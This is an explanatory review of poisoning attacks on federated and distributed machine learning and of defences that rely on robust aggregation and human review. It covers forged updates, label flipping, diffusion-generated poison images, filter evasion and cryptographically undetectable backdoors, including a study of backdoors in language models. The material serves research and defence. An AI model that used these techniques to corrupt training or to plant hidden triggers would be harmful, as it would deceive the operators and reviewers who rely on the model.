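# Data poisoning in federated and distributed machine learning, and defences that rely on human review

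## How distributed training works and where people can review it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate devices or organisations. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only a local update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it predicts). A coordinating computer, the server, combines the local updates into a shared global model. Engineers at Google introduced the term in 2016. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list later uses, including next-word prediction on Android phones, personalised speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and models that hospitals and banks train jointly on medical records and financial data.

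The server accepts contributions from computers it does not control, so anyone who controls some of the clients, or just the scenes their cameras record, can make the global model learn something wrong. Researchers call this poisoning. Some defences are automatic filters. Others let a person notice the damage early, and what that person can look at depends on how training works.

### One round of federated learning

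*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the standard algorithm, federated averaging, which runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. First, the server selects some clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Those clients download the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, which usually means taking small batches of examples, measuring the model's error on them and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. The server then collects the results, dropping clients that take too long. Finally, it applies the average to the global model, and the next round begins.

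Write $w^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ ends up with, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total number held by the clients in that round. The new global model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$$

so a client with more examples counts for more. Suppose three honest clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one parameter of the global model stands at 2.0. Local training takes it to 2.4 on the smallest client, 2.1 on the middle one and 1.9 on the largest. The new value is 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.01. The server gets the same answer by averaging the local updates (+0.4, +0.1 and −0.1), which come to +0.01. It does this for every parameter, often millions of them.

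Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a poor model, but it works better if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each model on its own 600 images. The average of two models performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it did clearly better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same global model. The method also needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a result after every training step, because clients do more training locally before they report.

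In the example, one client's update lowered the parameter and the other two raised it, though all three clients were honest. Clients have different data because people type differently and drones fly over different streets. Such uneven data, called non-IID data, is normal in federated learning. It makes attackers harder to detect, because an honest client with unusual data can send an update that looks as odd as a poisoned one.

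### Split learning and training without a server

Split learning divides the network between the client, which runs the first layers, and the server, which runs the rest. The client passes an image through its layers and sends the server the resulting intermediate values, so the image never leaves the device. The server finishes the calculation, works out the error and returns the signal the client needs to adjust its layers. *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (Ottun, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, reports experiments that split the network between the layers that pick out visual features and the layers that turn those features into a classification.

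Clients can also train without a server. Each one trains its own model, averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours, and repeats these steps until the separate models converge. Avent and colleagues point out that somebody must still choose the model and the algorithm, and debug them. Review is awkward in this arrangement because each client sees only what its neighbours send, and no single computer receives every client's update.

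### Millions of phones, ten drones

The same algorithm runs at very different scales. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" training, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" training, typically with 2 to 100 organisations or data centres. In cross-device training, the server has no lasting identifier for a client, and a client may take part only once in training a given model. Cross-silo clients are identifiable and take part in repeated rounds.

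Daly and colleagues report that Google trained a Japanese keyboard model under its older system in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Ottun's testbed for drone fleets consists of ten Raspberry Pi computers, small boards like those inside many robots, wired to a laptop that acts as the server. Each board holds an equal share of a collection of litter photographs.

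Each drone on that testbed supplies a tenth of the average, while a phone in the keyboard system supplies, on average, about 0.015% of one round. To control a tenth of the clients, an attacker would need one drone or 850,000 phones. A technician can also open up and inspect a suspect drone in the workshop, which nobody can do with a phone that the server cannot identify. A drone fleet doesn't fit fully into either of the two categories. It has few clients and knows which they are, but its cameras film streets where anyone can stand and could affect the training data.

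### Poisoning and the attacker's reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines terms for these attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the client then trains as usual on the poisoned data and sends the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the local update itself. If the smallest client in the example above, which has 100 examples, sends +10 where honest training would have given +0.4, the parameter ends the round at 2.97 instead of 2.01. The attacker doesn't need a photograph or sentence that would have produced the +10.

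Attackers also have different aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues cite face-recognition models that researchers poisoned so that a trigger object, such as a pair of sunglasses or earrings, caused the wrong answer. Such a model can perform normally on faces without the trigger, so a good accuracy score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The institute uses a separate term, targeted poisoning, for attacks on a few chosen inputs that involve no trigger object. A reviewer who looks only at average accuracy can miss those as well.

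How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the system they can reach. Tampering with what a camera sees requires the least access. Ottun describes attackers who smear or block a drone's lens, or put up printed patches that vision models misread. This counts as poisoning only if the drone keeps the images and trains on them; fooling a model that is already trained is a different attack, called evasion. Someone who controls the scene does not necessarily control the image's label. Phone keyboards are more exposed in this respect. McMahan and colleagues note that typed text supplies its own labels, because the model learns to predict the next word. Whoever types on the phone therefore writes both the example and the label.

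An attacker who reaches the stored data can change pictures and labels, and one who controls the device can also carry out model poisoning. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, explain that encryption protects data on disk and in transit, but that training needs the data unencrypted in memory, and that an intruder can corrupt the local update before the client encrypts it. In Ottun's threat model, the attacker may corrupt the data on one or more clients but cannot rewrite the trained local model or falsify the device's performance readings. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the hardware that shields code and data even from the machine's owner, could enforce this restriction. A drone without one would be exposed to attacks that Ottun's experiments do not cover.

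The attacker may also control many devices, by infecting real ones or by inventing them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes inventing devices as a Sybil attack, in which one person or a small group poses as many clients.

The compromised share and the poisoned share are easily confused. The compromised share is the fraction of clients that the attacker controls, and the poisoned share is the fraction of a compromised client's training data that the attacker has corrupted. Ottun varied both, corrupting between 5% and 30% of the data on one, four, seven or all ten of the boards. Because the boards hold equal amounts of data, multiplying the two shares gives the corrupted fraction of the whole. One board with 20% of its images corrupted and four boards with 5% each both come to 2% of all the images, but someone comparing the boards would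 see one client that stands out in the first case and four that are each slightly off in the second. With all ten compromised, there is no honest client left to compare them with. The statement "10% of the data was poisoned" does not specify which share is meant or how the corrupted data is spread across clients. The poisoned share does not apply to a forged update, because the attacker need not have used any data.

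### Where people can step in

In proactive human review, people check the data, a suspicious client or the trained model before harm occurs, usually after an automatic monitor has alerted them.

Before training, people can correct labels, discard damaged images and look for examples that do not belong in the data. Ottun's survey of oversight methods describes experts who draw boxes around the relevant objects in complicated road scenes, so that a vehicle's recognition model learns from data a person has examined.

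During training, people can examine clients, but they rarely do so by reading updates. One local update in Ottun's classification network is a list of about two million numbers, one for each parameter, and no one can see a backdoor in it by eye. A program therefore raises a flag, which is a warning that a person should look at a particular client. That person may clear the client, investigate it further or remove it from training.

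Finally, people can review the model itself before release. Avent and colleagues describe the normal launch process for a federated model. Staff check its quality manually, engineers compare it with the old model on a limited number of devices, and then they roll it out in stages so they can withdraw it if it behaves badly. The half-trained models that phones download during training make no live predictions for the user, so reviewers have time to carry out these checks. Vassilev and colleagues also describe model inspection, a family of techniques that analyse a finished model for signs of poisoning.

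In human-in-the-loop review, a person approves each step before it takes effect, as when a radiologist confirms every anomaly that a program marks on a scan. In human-on-the-loop review, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, like a driver supervising an automated car. The keyboard training run described above involved 19.5 million client contributions (3,000 rounds of 6,500), too many for anyone to approve one by one. A person could instead approve the removal of a flagged client or the release of the final model. With ten drones, a person could conceivably approve each client's participation in each round.

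Even the flags alone can be too many for a reviewer to check. Suppose that 65 of the 6,500 phones in a round are compromised, and that a monitor flags 60 of them along with 5% of the honest phones. The reviewer then has 60 correct flags and about 322 false ones to check, so the precision, or the fraction of flags that are correct, is 16%. In a fleet of ten drones with one compromised, the same error rate produces about one false flag every two rounds. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that watches a large and mostly honest population.

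### What privacy hides from the reviewer

All this inspection conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, which is to let nobody else see a client's data. McMahan and colleagues designed it for material such as private photographs, messages and passwords. A reviewer at the server cannot check a client's training set. Only the data's owner can, such as a phone user or a hospital's staff, and that review is worthless if the owner is the attacker.

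Inspecting local updates instead of the raw data also exposes private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word. Such a model commonly has parameters tied to single words, and training changes each one only if the user has typed its word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the words the user has recently typed.

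Their remedy, secure aggregation, works because averaging requires only the sum of the clients' values. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 1 and 6, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 52, and B and C on 18. A sends 4 + 37 + 52 = 93. B sends 1 − 37 + 18 = −18, which wraps to 82. C sends 6 − 52 − 18 = −64, which wraps to 36. Each message looks random by itself, but the three add up to 211, which wraps to 11, the true total. The full protocol adds a second layer of masking and a way to reconstruct missing masks, so that it still works when up to a third of the clients drop out.

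The total then reveals that at least one user typed a certain word, but not which user. Similarly, it may show a strange change without revealing who caused it. Bonawitz and colleagues were guarding against a prying server, and their analysis assumes that every client follows the protocol honestly, an assumption that poisoning breaks.

Secure aggregation weakens many automatic defences, which also affects the people who depend on their flags. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) sorts defences into robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme updates, and filters that exclude suspicious clients. In their usual form, both need to compare one update with another. Raj P V and colleagues say that a server can inspect local updates only when secure aggregation is not in use. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*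 (2026) mentions two schemes that try to get round this. One computes similarity between updates while they remain encrypted, and the other borrows from group testing, the method of pooling samples to find the infected few. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a defence that evaluates only the combined model. Clients report how well the model performs on their own data, and the server uses the reports to adjust each client's reputation. This is compatible with secure aggregation, but it relies on reports from the clients under suspicion. Ottun assumes secure aggregation and looks for evidence in the activity of the devices' processors.

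Switching off secure aggregation would not fully solve the problem either. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in water plants, argues that an update cannot show whether the data used to compute it were genuine. In its experiments, corrupted data got past most robust aggregation rules without the attacker having to tailor the attack to evade them. The exception was a rule that requires the server to hold its own clean dataset, and many projects use federated learning partly because they lack such a dataset.

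Google has since built a system, described by Daly and colleagues, in which phones no longer compute updates. Instead, they encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments on the server side, where Google's own operators cannot read it. For the same Japanese keyboard model, the new system received 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while the older one had drawn on 8.5 million phones in 38 days. This stretches the older definition of federated learning, under which the data stayed on the device. Because phones now send examples instead of updates, an attacker can no longer forge an update but can still poison the data. People still cannot look at the examples, but outsiders can read the Python program that processes them. Google publishes the program in a public log, and each phone checks for that entry before it uploads anything. Such a program could in principle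 screen the examples for poison without anyone seeing them. Daly and colleagues built the system for privacy and speed, and they report no test of it against poisoning.

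## What mathematical results say about filtering poisoned updates

A server that can read each local update can use robust aggregation instead of a plain average. Mathematicians have proved how much protection the best-known aggregation rules give and under what conditions. Some of the proofs cover every possible way of judging the updates, so their limits also apply to a human reviewer who sees only the updates.

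### One client can move a plain average anywhere

Suppose ten drones train one model. For one of its parameters, nine honest drones send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An attacker controls the tenth drone and sends −21. The average of all ten is then −1.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can do this for any target. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a machine that may send anything at all, through a fault or through malice.) To make the average of $m$ updates equal $U$, the attacker sends

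$$V_m = mU - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} V_i$$

which in the example is 10 × (−1.2) − 9 = −21. The same formula works for all the parameters at once. Giving clients different weights, as federated averaging does, doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero, and the server can't set it to zero without knowing who the attacker is. The proof assumes that the attacker knows everybody else's updates. One who doesn't would miss the exact target but could still wreck the model with a large enough number.

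### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the average, both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that clients sent for that parameter. With ten drones this means halfway between the fifth and sixth values, which gives 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If $\beta$ is the fraction dropped at each end, and $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$, the result is

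$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the server drops −21 and 1.2 and averages the other eight values, which gives 0.975.

In this analysis, clients send gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the error fastest, and the server takes a step the opposite way. Write $s$ for the number of examples on each client and $\alpha$ for the compromised share. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Yin and colleagues proved that training with the trimmed mean ends within

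$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}$$

of the best possible parameters. The median adds a further $1/s$, which matters only if clients hold little data. They also proved that no method can beat this formula when the error function is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

The term $1/\sqrt{sm}$ is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$ is the damage from the attacker, and it doesn't depend on the number of clients. Recruiting another million phones therefore won't reduce this damage if the attacker keeps the same share of them, although more examples on each phone would reduce both terms.

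Yin and colleagues also ran a small test on handwritten digits with 40 simulated machines. They changed every label on two of the machines, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained by plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It reached 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

The guarantees depend on conditions that a fleet may not meet. Every client's examples must come independently from the same source. For the trimmed mean, $\beta$ must be at least as large as $\alpha$, so someone has to set an upper limit on the compromised share in advance. The median theorem doesn't require this limit, but it holds only if, roughly, there are more clients than parameters. Ottun's drone testbed has ten boards and a network of about two million parameters. The server could still compute a median, but the theorem's guarantee would not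 apply.

Large models are a problem for both rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about the noise in honest gradients, the error of both can exceed the optimal error by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, or about 1,400 for a model with two million parameters. Both rules check each parameter separately, so an attacker can shift every parameter by an amount too small to look suspicious, and these shifts add up.

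### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that compares whole updates. They called it Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. The operator first chooses $f$, the number of attackers the system should withstand. The server then gives each update $V_i$ a score,

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m - f - 2$ updates closest to $V_i$. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. In the example with $f$ = 1, each score adds up seven squared distances. A drone that sent 1.0 scores 0.08, and the one that sent −21 scores about 3,375.

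The score must leave out the distant updates. If it counted every distance, one attacker could send an extreme value that pulls the average far from the honest updates, and a second, working with the first, could send that average. The server would choose the second attacker's update, because the average has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f + 2$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers. Ten clients can therefore tolerate three attackers, while tolerating four requires at least eleven clients. Under this condition, the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the right direction, even if it came from an attacker, because Krum chooses an update only if it lies about as close to its neighbours as an honest update does.

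The honest updates must also all come from the same distribution, and their scatter must be small compared with the length of the true gradient. For ten clients, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about a fifth of that length with one attacker and about a ninth with three. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best state, so the limit on scatter gets hard to meet late in training. Clients can reduce the scatter by averaging over more examples at each step, but only up to a point.

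*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the error of a slightly altered version of Krum without assuming the scatter condition. The squared distance between the update Krum selects and the honest average is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{m-2f}\right)$ times the average squared scatter of the honest updates. That factor is 6.75 for one attacker among ten clients and 10.5 for three. The bound therefore allows an attacker more influence when the honest clients' updates differ more.

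Discarding nine updates out of ten also wastes updates from honest participants, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. No one had proved that MultiKrum is robust until February 2026, when Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published a proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The paper also tightened the known bounds for Krum.

### Uneven data leaves an error that no rule removes

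In a second version of the example, the attacker sends 0.8 instead of −21. The honest drone that previously sent 0.8 now sends −1, because it has filmed something the other drones have never seen.

| | Attacker sends −21 | Attacker sends 0.8, honest drone sends −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the nine honest drones | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain average of all ten | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
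| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean keeps the attacker's value and drops the honest −1. The plain average equals the honest average here, and all three robust rules miss it. The attacker does not harm this parameter, but the model loses what it could have learned from the rare footage. A reviewer who used Krum scores to decide which drone to inspect would also pick the wrong one, since the honest drone scores about 27 and the attacker 0.32.

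In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this loss with no attacker present. They trained a digit classifier on 20 clients with uneven data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The filtered models had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

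Bucketing shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the filter to the group averages, which differ less than the original updates. With groups of two, accuracy rose to 93.27% for Krum and 95.59% for the median. However, one attacker now contaminates a whole group, so the poisoned fraction of the filter's inputs can double.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no filter can fully remove the effect of poisoned updates in the worst case, because the server cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client with rare data. The remaining error is at least proportional to the share of clients that are compromised multiplied by a measure of how much the honest clients' updates differ, and more rounds of training do not reduce it.

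Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found how many attackers a system can withstand under a more realistic model of disagreement. Write $H$ for the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ for client $i$'s gradient when the model has parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla L_H(\theta)$ for the honest average. They assume that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

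Here $G$ limits the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ limits how fast it grows away from that model. For strongly convex errors, any method that tolerates $f$ attackers among $m$ clients must satisfy

$$\frac{f}{m} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{error} \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl curves. If $B$ is zero, the limit is the classical one: attackers must be fewer than half. If $B^2$ is 2, they must be fewer than a quarter, so ten drones can withstand two. At a $B^2$ of 8, a single attacker among the ten is already too many.

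The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical messages. In both, one group of $f$ clients has data that favour one model, another group of the same size has data that favour a second model, and the remaining clients lean weakly towards the second model. The first group are the attackers in one situation, and the second group are the attackers in the other. Whichever model the server chooses is bad in at least one of the two situations.

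This argument applies to whoever or whatever does the choosing, so a person at the server who sees only updates faces the same limit as the filter. For this problem, a reviewer's value comes from information outside the updates, which the theorem doesn't cover. A reviewer can get that information by telephoning a hospital, bringing a drone into the workshop or looking at the drone's pictures.

The one mathematical exception is a model large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly. The differences between honest clients' updates then vanish towards the end of training ($G$ is zero), and attackers stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that robust training reaches the right answer in this case, provided the compromised share is small enough relative to $B$. A vehicle fleet that keeps driving on new streets may never reach that perfect fit.

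Ordinary attacks may also do less damage than the worst case allows. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple regression with seven honest clients, each holding one different data point, and three attackers. Training with a trimmed mean and an extra step to reduce the differences between updates still succeeded under four known attacks.

### Poisoned data can imitate forged updates

Even if trusted hardware stops clients from forging updates, they can still poison their data, and for a certain class of models this threat is no weaker. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, for these models, if an attacker can steer the global model to some target by forging gradients, a poisoned dataset exists that brings the model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

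The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own local model and a global model links them. It has three steps. First, the attacker's forged gradients must converge to a fixed value. Second, a client that kept one particular bad local model unchanged would send the server that same value. Third, a client with enough data can make the training procedure learn whatever model its data support, so the attacker invents inputs, labels them with the bad model and trains as instructed.

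The theorem assumes convex error functions, a constant step size, and a learning procedure that gives every client with enough data its intended model. Linear and logistic regression meet these assumptions, but deep neural networks generally don't unless the clients train only the last layer.

In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest clients held 6,000 images each and the attacker contributed 2,000 invented ones. The global model learned to label each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. Some of the invented pixels had values outside the range of a normal image. A version with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed far more images. Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a simple protection against the forged-gradient version of the attack, which failed once they changed the training formula to cap any one client's influence.

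In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested how far this carries over to whole neural networks. They started from a malicious gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. On a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent, poison making up 1% of each batch caused training to collapse in three runs out of four. With Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each step, the attack only slowed learning and lowered peak accuracy. At 20% poison, the model peaked at 62.1% accuracy after 22 passes through the data, instead of 67.1% after 4. Poisoned data succeeded less often than forged gradients did. An image in this test has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the network has parameters, and many malicious gradients therefore have no image that produces them.

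The attacker in those experiments also saw the model at every training step and made new poison each time. A compromised client could perhaps do this, but someone who sticks a printed patch on a wall could not.

Proof that a client did its calculations correctly is therefore weak reassurance for a reviewer who sees only updates. Looking at the data helps more. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their attack weakened when every poisoned image had to stay close to a real one, so having to get images past a human reviewer probably limits an attacker, though the study didn't test this on people. Even full access to the data may not be enough to identify poisoning in tasks with no agreed right answer, such as deciding which posts are abusive. As Farhadkhani and colleagues observe, the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and insist that it reflects sincere opinions, and a reviewer who rejects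 unusual opinions may silence a real minority.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Other reviewers see only the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. They prove that, in some settings, the bank cannot detect this backdoor.

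One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker determines the model's answer. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ. Testing the model's answers therefore can't feasibly reveal the tampering, although someone who examined the parameters might notice the checker. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

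A second backdoor construction applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity and carries out the rest of the training honestly. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from a clean model, even given all the parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that ordinary deep networks go through.

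A human inspector could therefore run every feasible check on a model and still miss a backdoor. But the attacker in these proofs does the training or controls its random numbers. In federated learning, that would be whoever runs the server, not a client who contributes poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted through data to be detectable in general.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both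 succeeded when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof requires full access to the model and a representative sample of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. A reviewer might get such a sample from an incident but has no sure way of finding one beforehand. The proof concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. The result does not cover a client that forges its updates, because forging does not depend on labels.

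### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If inspection can fail, an operator may prefer to treat every model as suspect. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that no amount of gradient descent will change. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers neutralises a backdoor if the operator knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it. The operator could also demand proof that the training ran correctly, but that proof would have to cover the source of the random numbers as well as the program.

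Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that in some cases an operator can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's parameters. Suppose, in a toy example, that the right answer for any number is three times that number, and the operator wants the answer for 7 but fears that 7 triggers a backdoor. The operator picks a random number, say 40, asks the model about 47 and 40, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get 141 − 120 = 21, so the model never receives the 7. If the model answers correctly on most random inputs, the result is probably right whatever the attacker planted.

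The method relies on knowing how the true answers are structured, in this case that they are proportional to the input. The true answers for photographs of litter have no obvious structure that could be used in the same way.

### From the theorems to a real fleet

To apply Allouah and colleagues' limit, an operator needs values for $G$ and $B$. Both describe only the honest clients, so measuring them requires knowing which clients are honest. The operator could estimate them just after every drone has passed inspection, but the values would change once the drones flew somewhere new. The number of attackers is just as uncertain, especially if one person can create fake clients. Most of these proofs also assume that each client sends a single gradient per round, whereas in federated averaging clients take many training steps before sending an update.

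The lower bounds describe the worst case, so an operator can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage a typical one would do. Those estimates have to come from experiments, which are hard to compare. Raj P V and colleagues complain that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data among clients, attack settings and measures of success, which makes it difficult to judge how a defence would perform in real conditions.

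## Attack families tested in simulation

Researchers usually study attacks in simulations, in which one computer trains every client's copy of the model in turn. They choose which clients attack, what the attackers do and how the data is spread among clients, and then test the finished global model. They often use the same few image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and aeroplanes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of a hundred kinds).

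Some attacks leave a wrong label or an odd image that a person could find by checking the right training examples. Others leave only an unusual model update, which a program might detect, or no visible trace.

### Wrong labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels in a compromised client's training data, such as from "dog" to "cat", and lets training run as usual. The attacker often wants the global model to misclassify one class while handling the others normally. The attack requires access to the stored data, but not knowledge of the model or tampering with the training software.

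*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) simulated 50 clients, with the CIFAR-10 photographs divided evenly and at random among them. Five clients trained in each of 200 rounds, and compromised clients labelled every dog as a cat. When 40% of the clients were compromised, the final model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

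Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, and the clean model recognised about 69% of them, so misclassifying every dog should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. It fell by only 3.9, so the model must have improved on other images. It probably got more cats right, because it now answered "cat" more often. A reviewer who checked each class separately would notice the failure on dogs at once, but one who looked only at overall accuracy could mistake the drop for an ordinary bad training run.

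The fraction of dogs that the model recognised fell by 8 percentage points when the compromised share was 10%, by 25 points at 20% and by 50 points at 30%. Attackers did the most harm by taking part often in the late rounds, because honest training could repair the model if they stopped early.

Attackers can also choose which classes to confuse. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks in which the attacker measures how similar the classes look to the network, then relabels the victim class as the one most similar to it, on the theory that the model will learn this mistake more easily. Tolpegin and colleagues' results give this theory little support. Their clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Yet with 40% of participants compromised, relabelling aeroplanes as birds reduced recognition of aeroplanes by 73 points, slightly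 more than the loss for dogs relabelled as cats.

Only the client's owner can see that a dog is labelled as a cat. Tolpegin and colleagues worked at the server, where they extracted the relevant parameters from each update and compressed them into a few numbers. Honest and compromised clients formed clearly separate groups when 2% to 20% of clients were compromised. All the clients in this test had similar data, which makes the groups easier to separate.

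### Altered and generated images

Raj P V and colleagues describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker instead keeps the correct labels and makes changes to the images that are too small to notice. A reviewer would see an ordinary picture with the right label, but in the network's internal calculations the picture resembles something else. Raj P V and colleagues consider these attacks unworkable when clients have uneven data.

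Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, generated poisoned images with a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise from real images, step by step, until it can turn pure noise into a new image. The attacker trains one on the compromised client's own pictures and adds a disturbance to the process. The resulting images keep the main features of real ones but impair the global model's training, with the aim of lowering its overall accuracy. The attacker needs a lot of computing power but no access beyond the client's data. Generating 3,000 images took about three and a half minutes on a data-centre processor. For weaker devices, Sun and colleagues suggest training the generator elsewhere and copying it to the clients.

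The simulation had 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. With 30% of clients compromised, the attack using generated images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 71.7%. Plain label flipping lowered it to 72.9%, a difference of about one point. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.3% with generated images and to 46.7% with label flipping.

Generated images are also harder to detect. Sun and colleagues tested eight detection methods on Fashion-MNIST. The methods worked well against label flipping and moderately well against images with added noise, but mostly missed the diffusion attack. An earlier image generator, VagueGAN, produced pictures so similar that the resulting updates clustered more tightly than honest ones. The diffusion model's pictures vary more, so the resulting updates spread out like honest ones.

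Robust aggregation gave mixed results. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, MultiKrum lost less than one point of accuracy at a compromised share of 30%, ending at 82.8%. Plain averaging lost more but ended at 84.7%, so the filter reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Sun and colleagues call the attack a substantial threat to every defence they tried. On CIFAR-100, however, a recent rule called LASA, which filters each layer of the network separately, lost only 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 for plain averaging.

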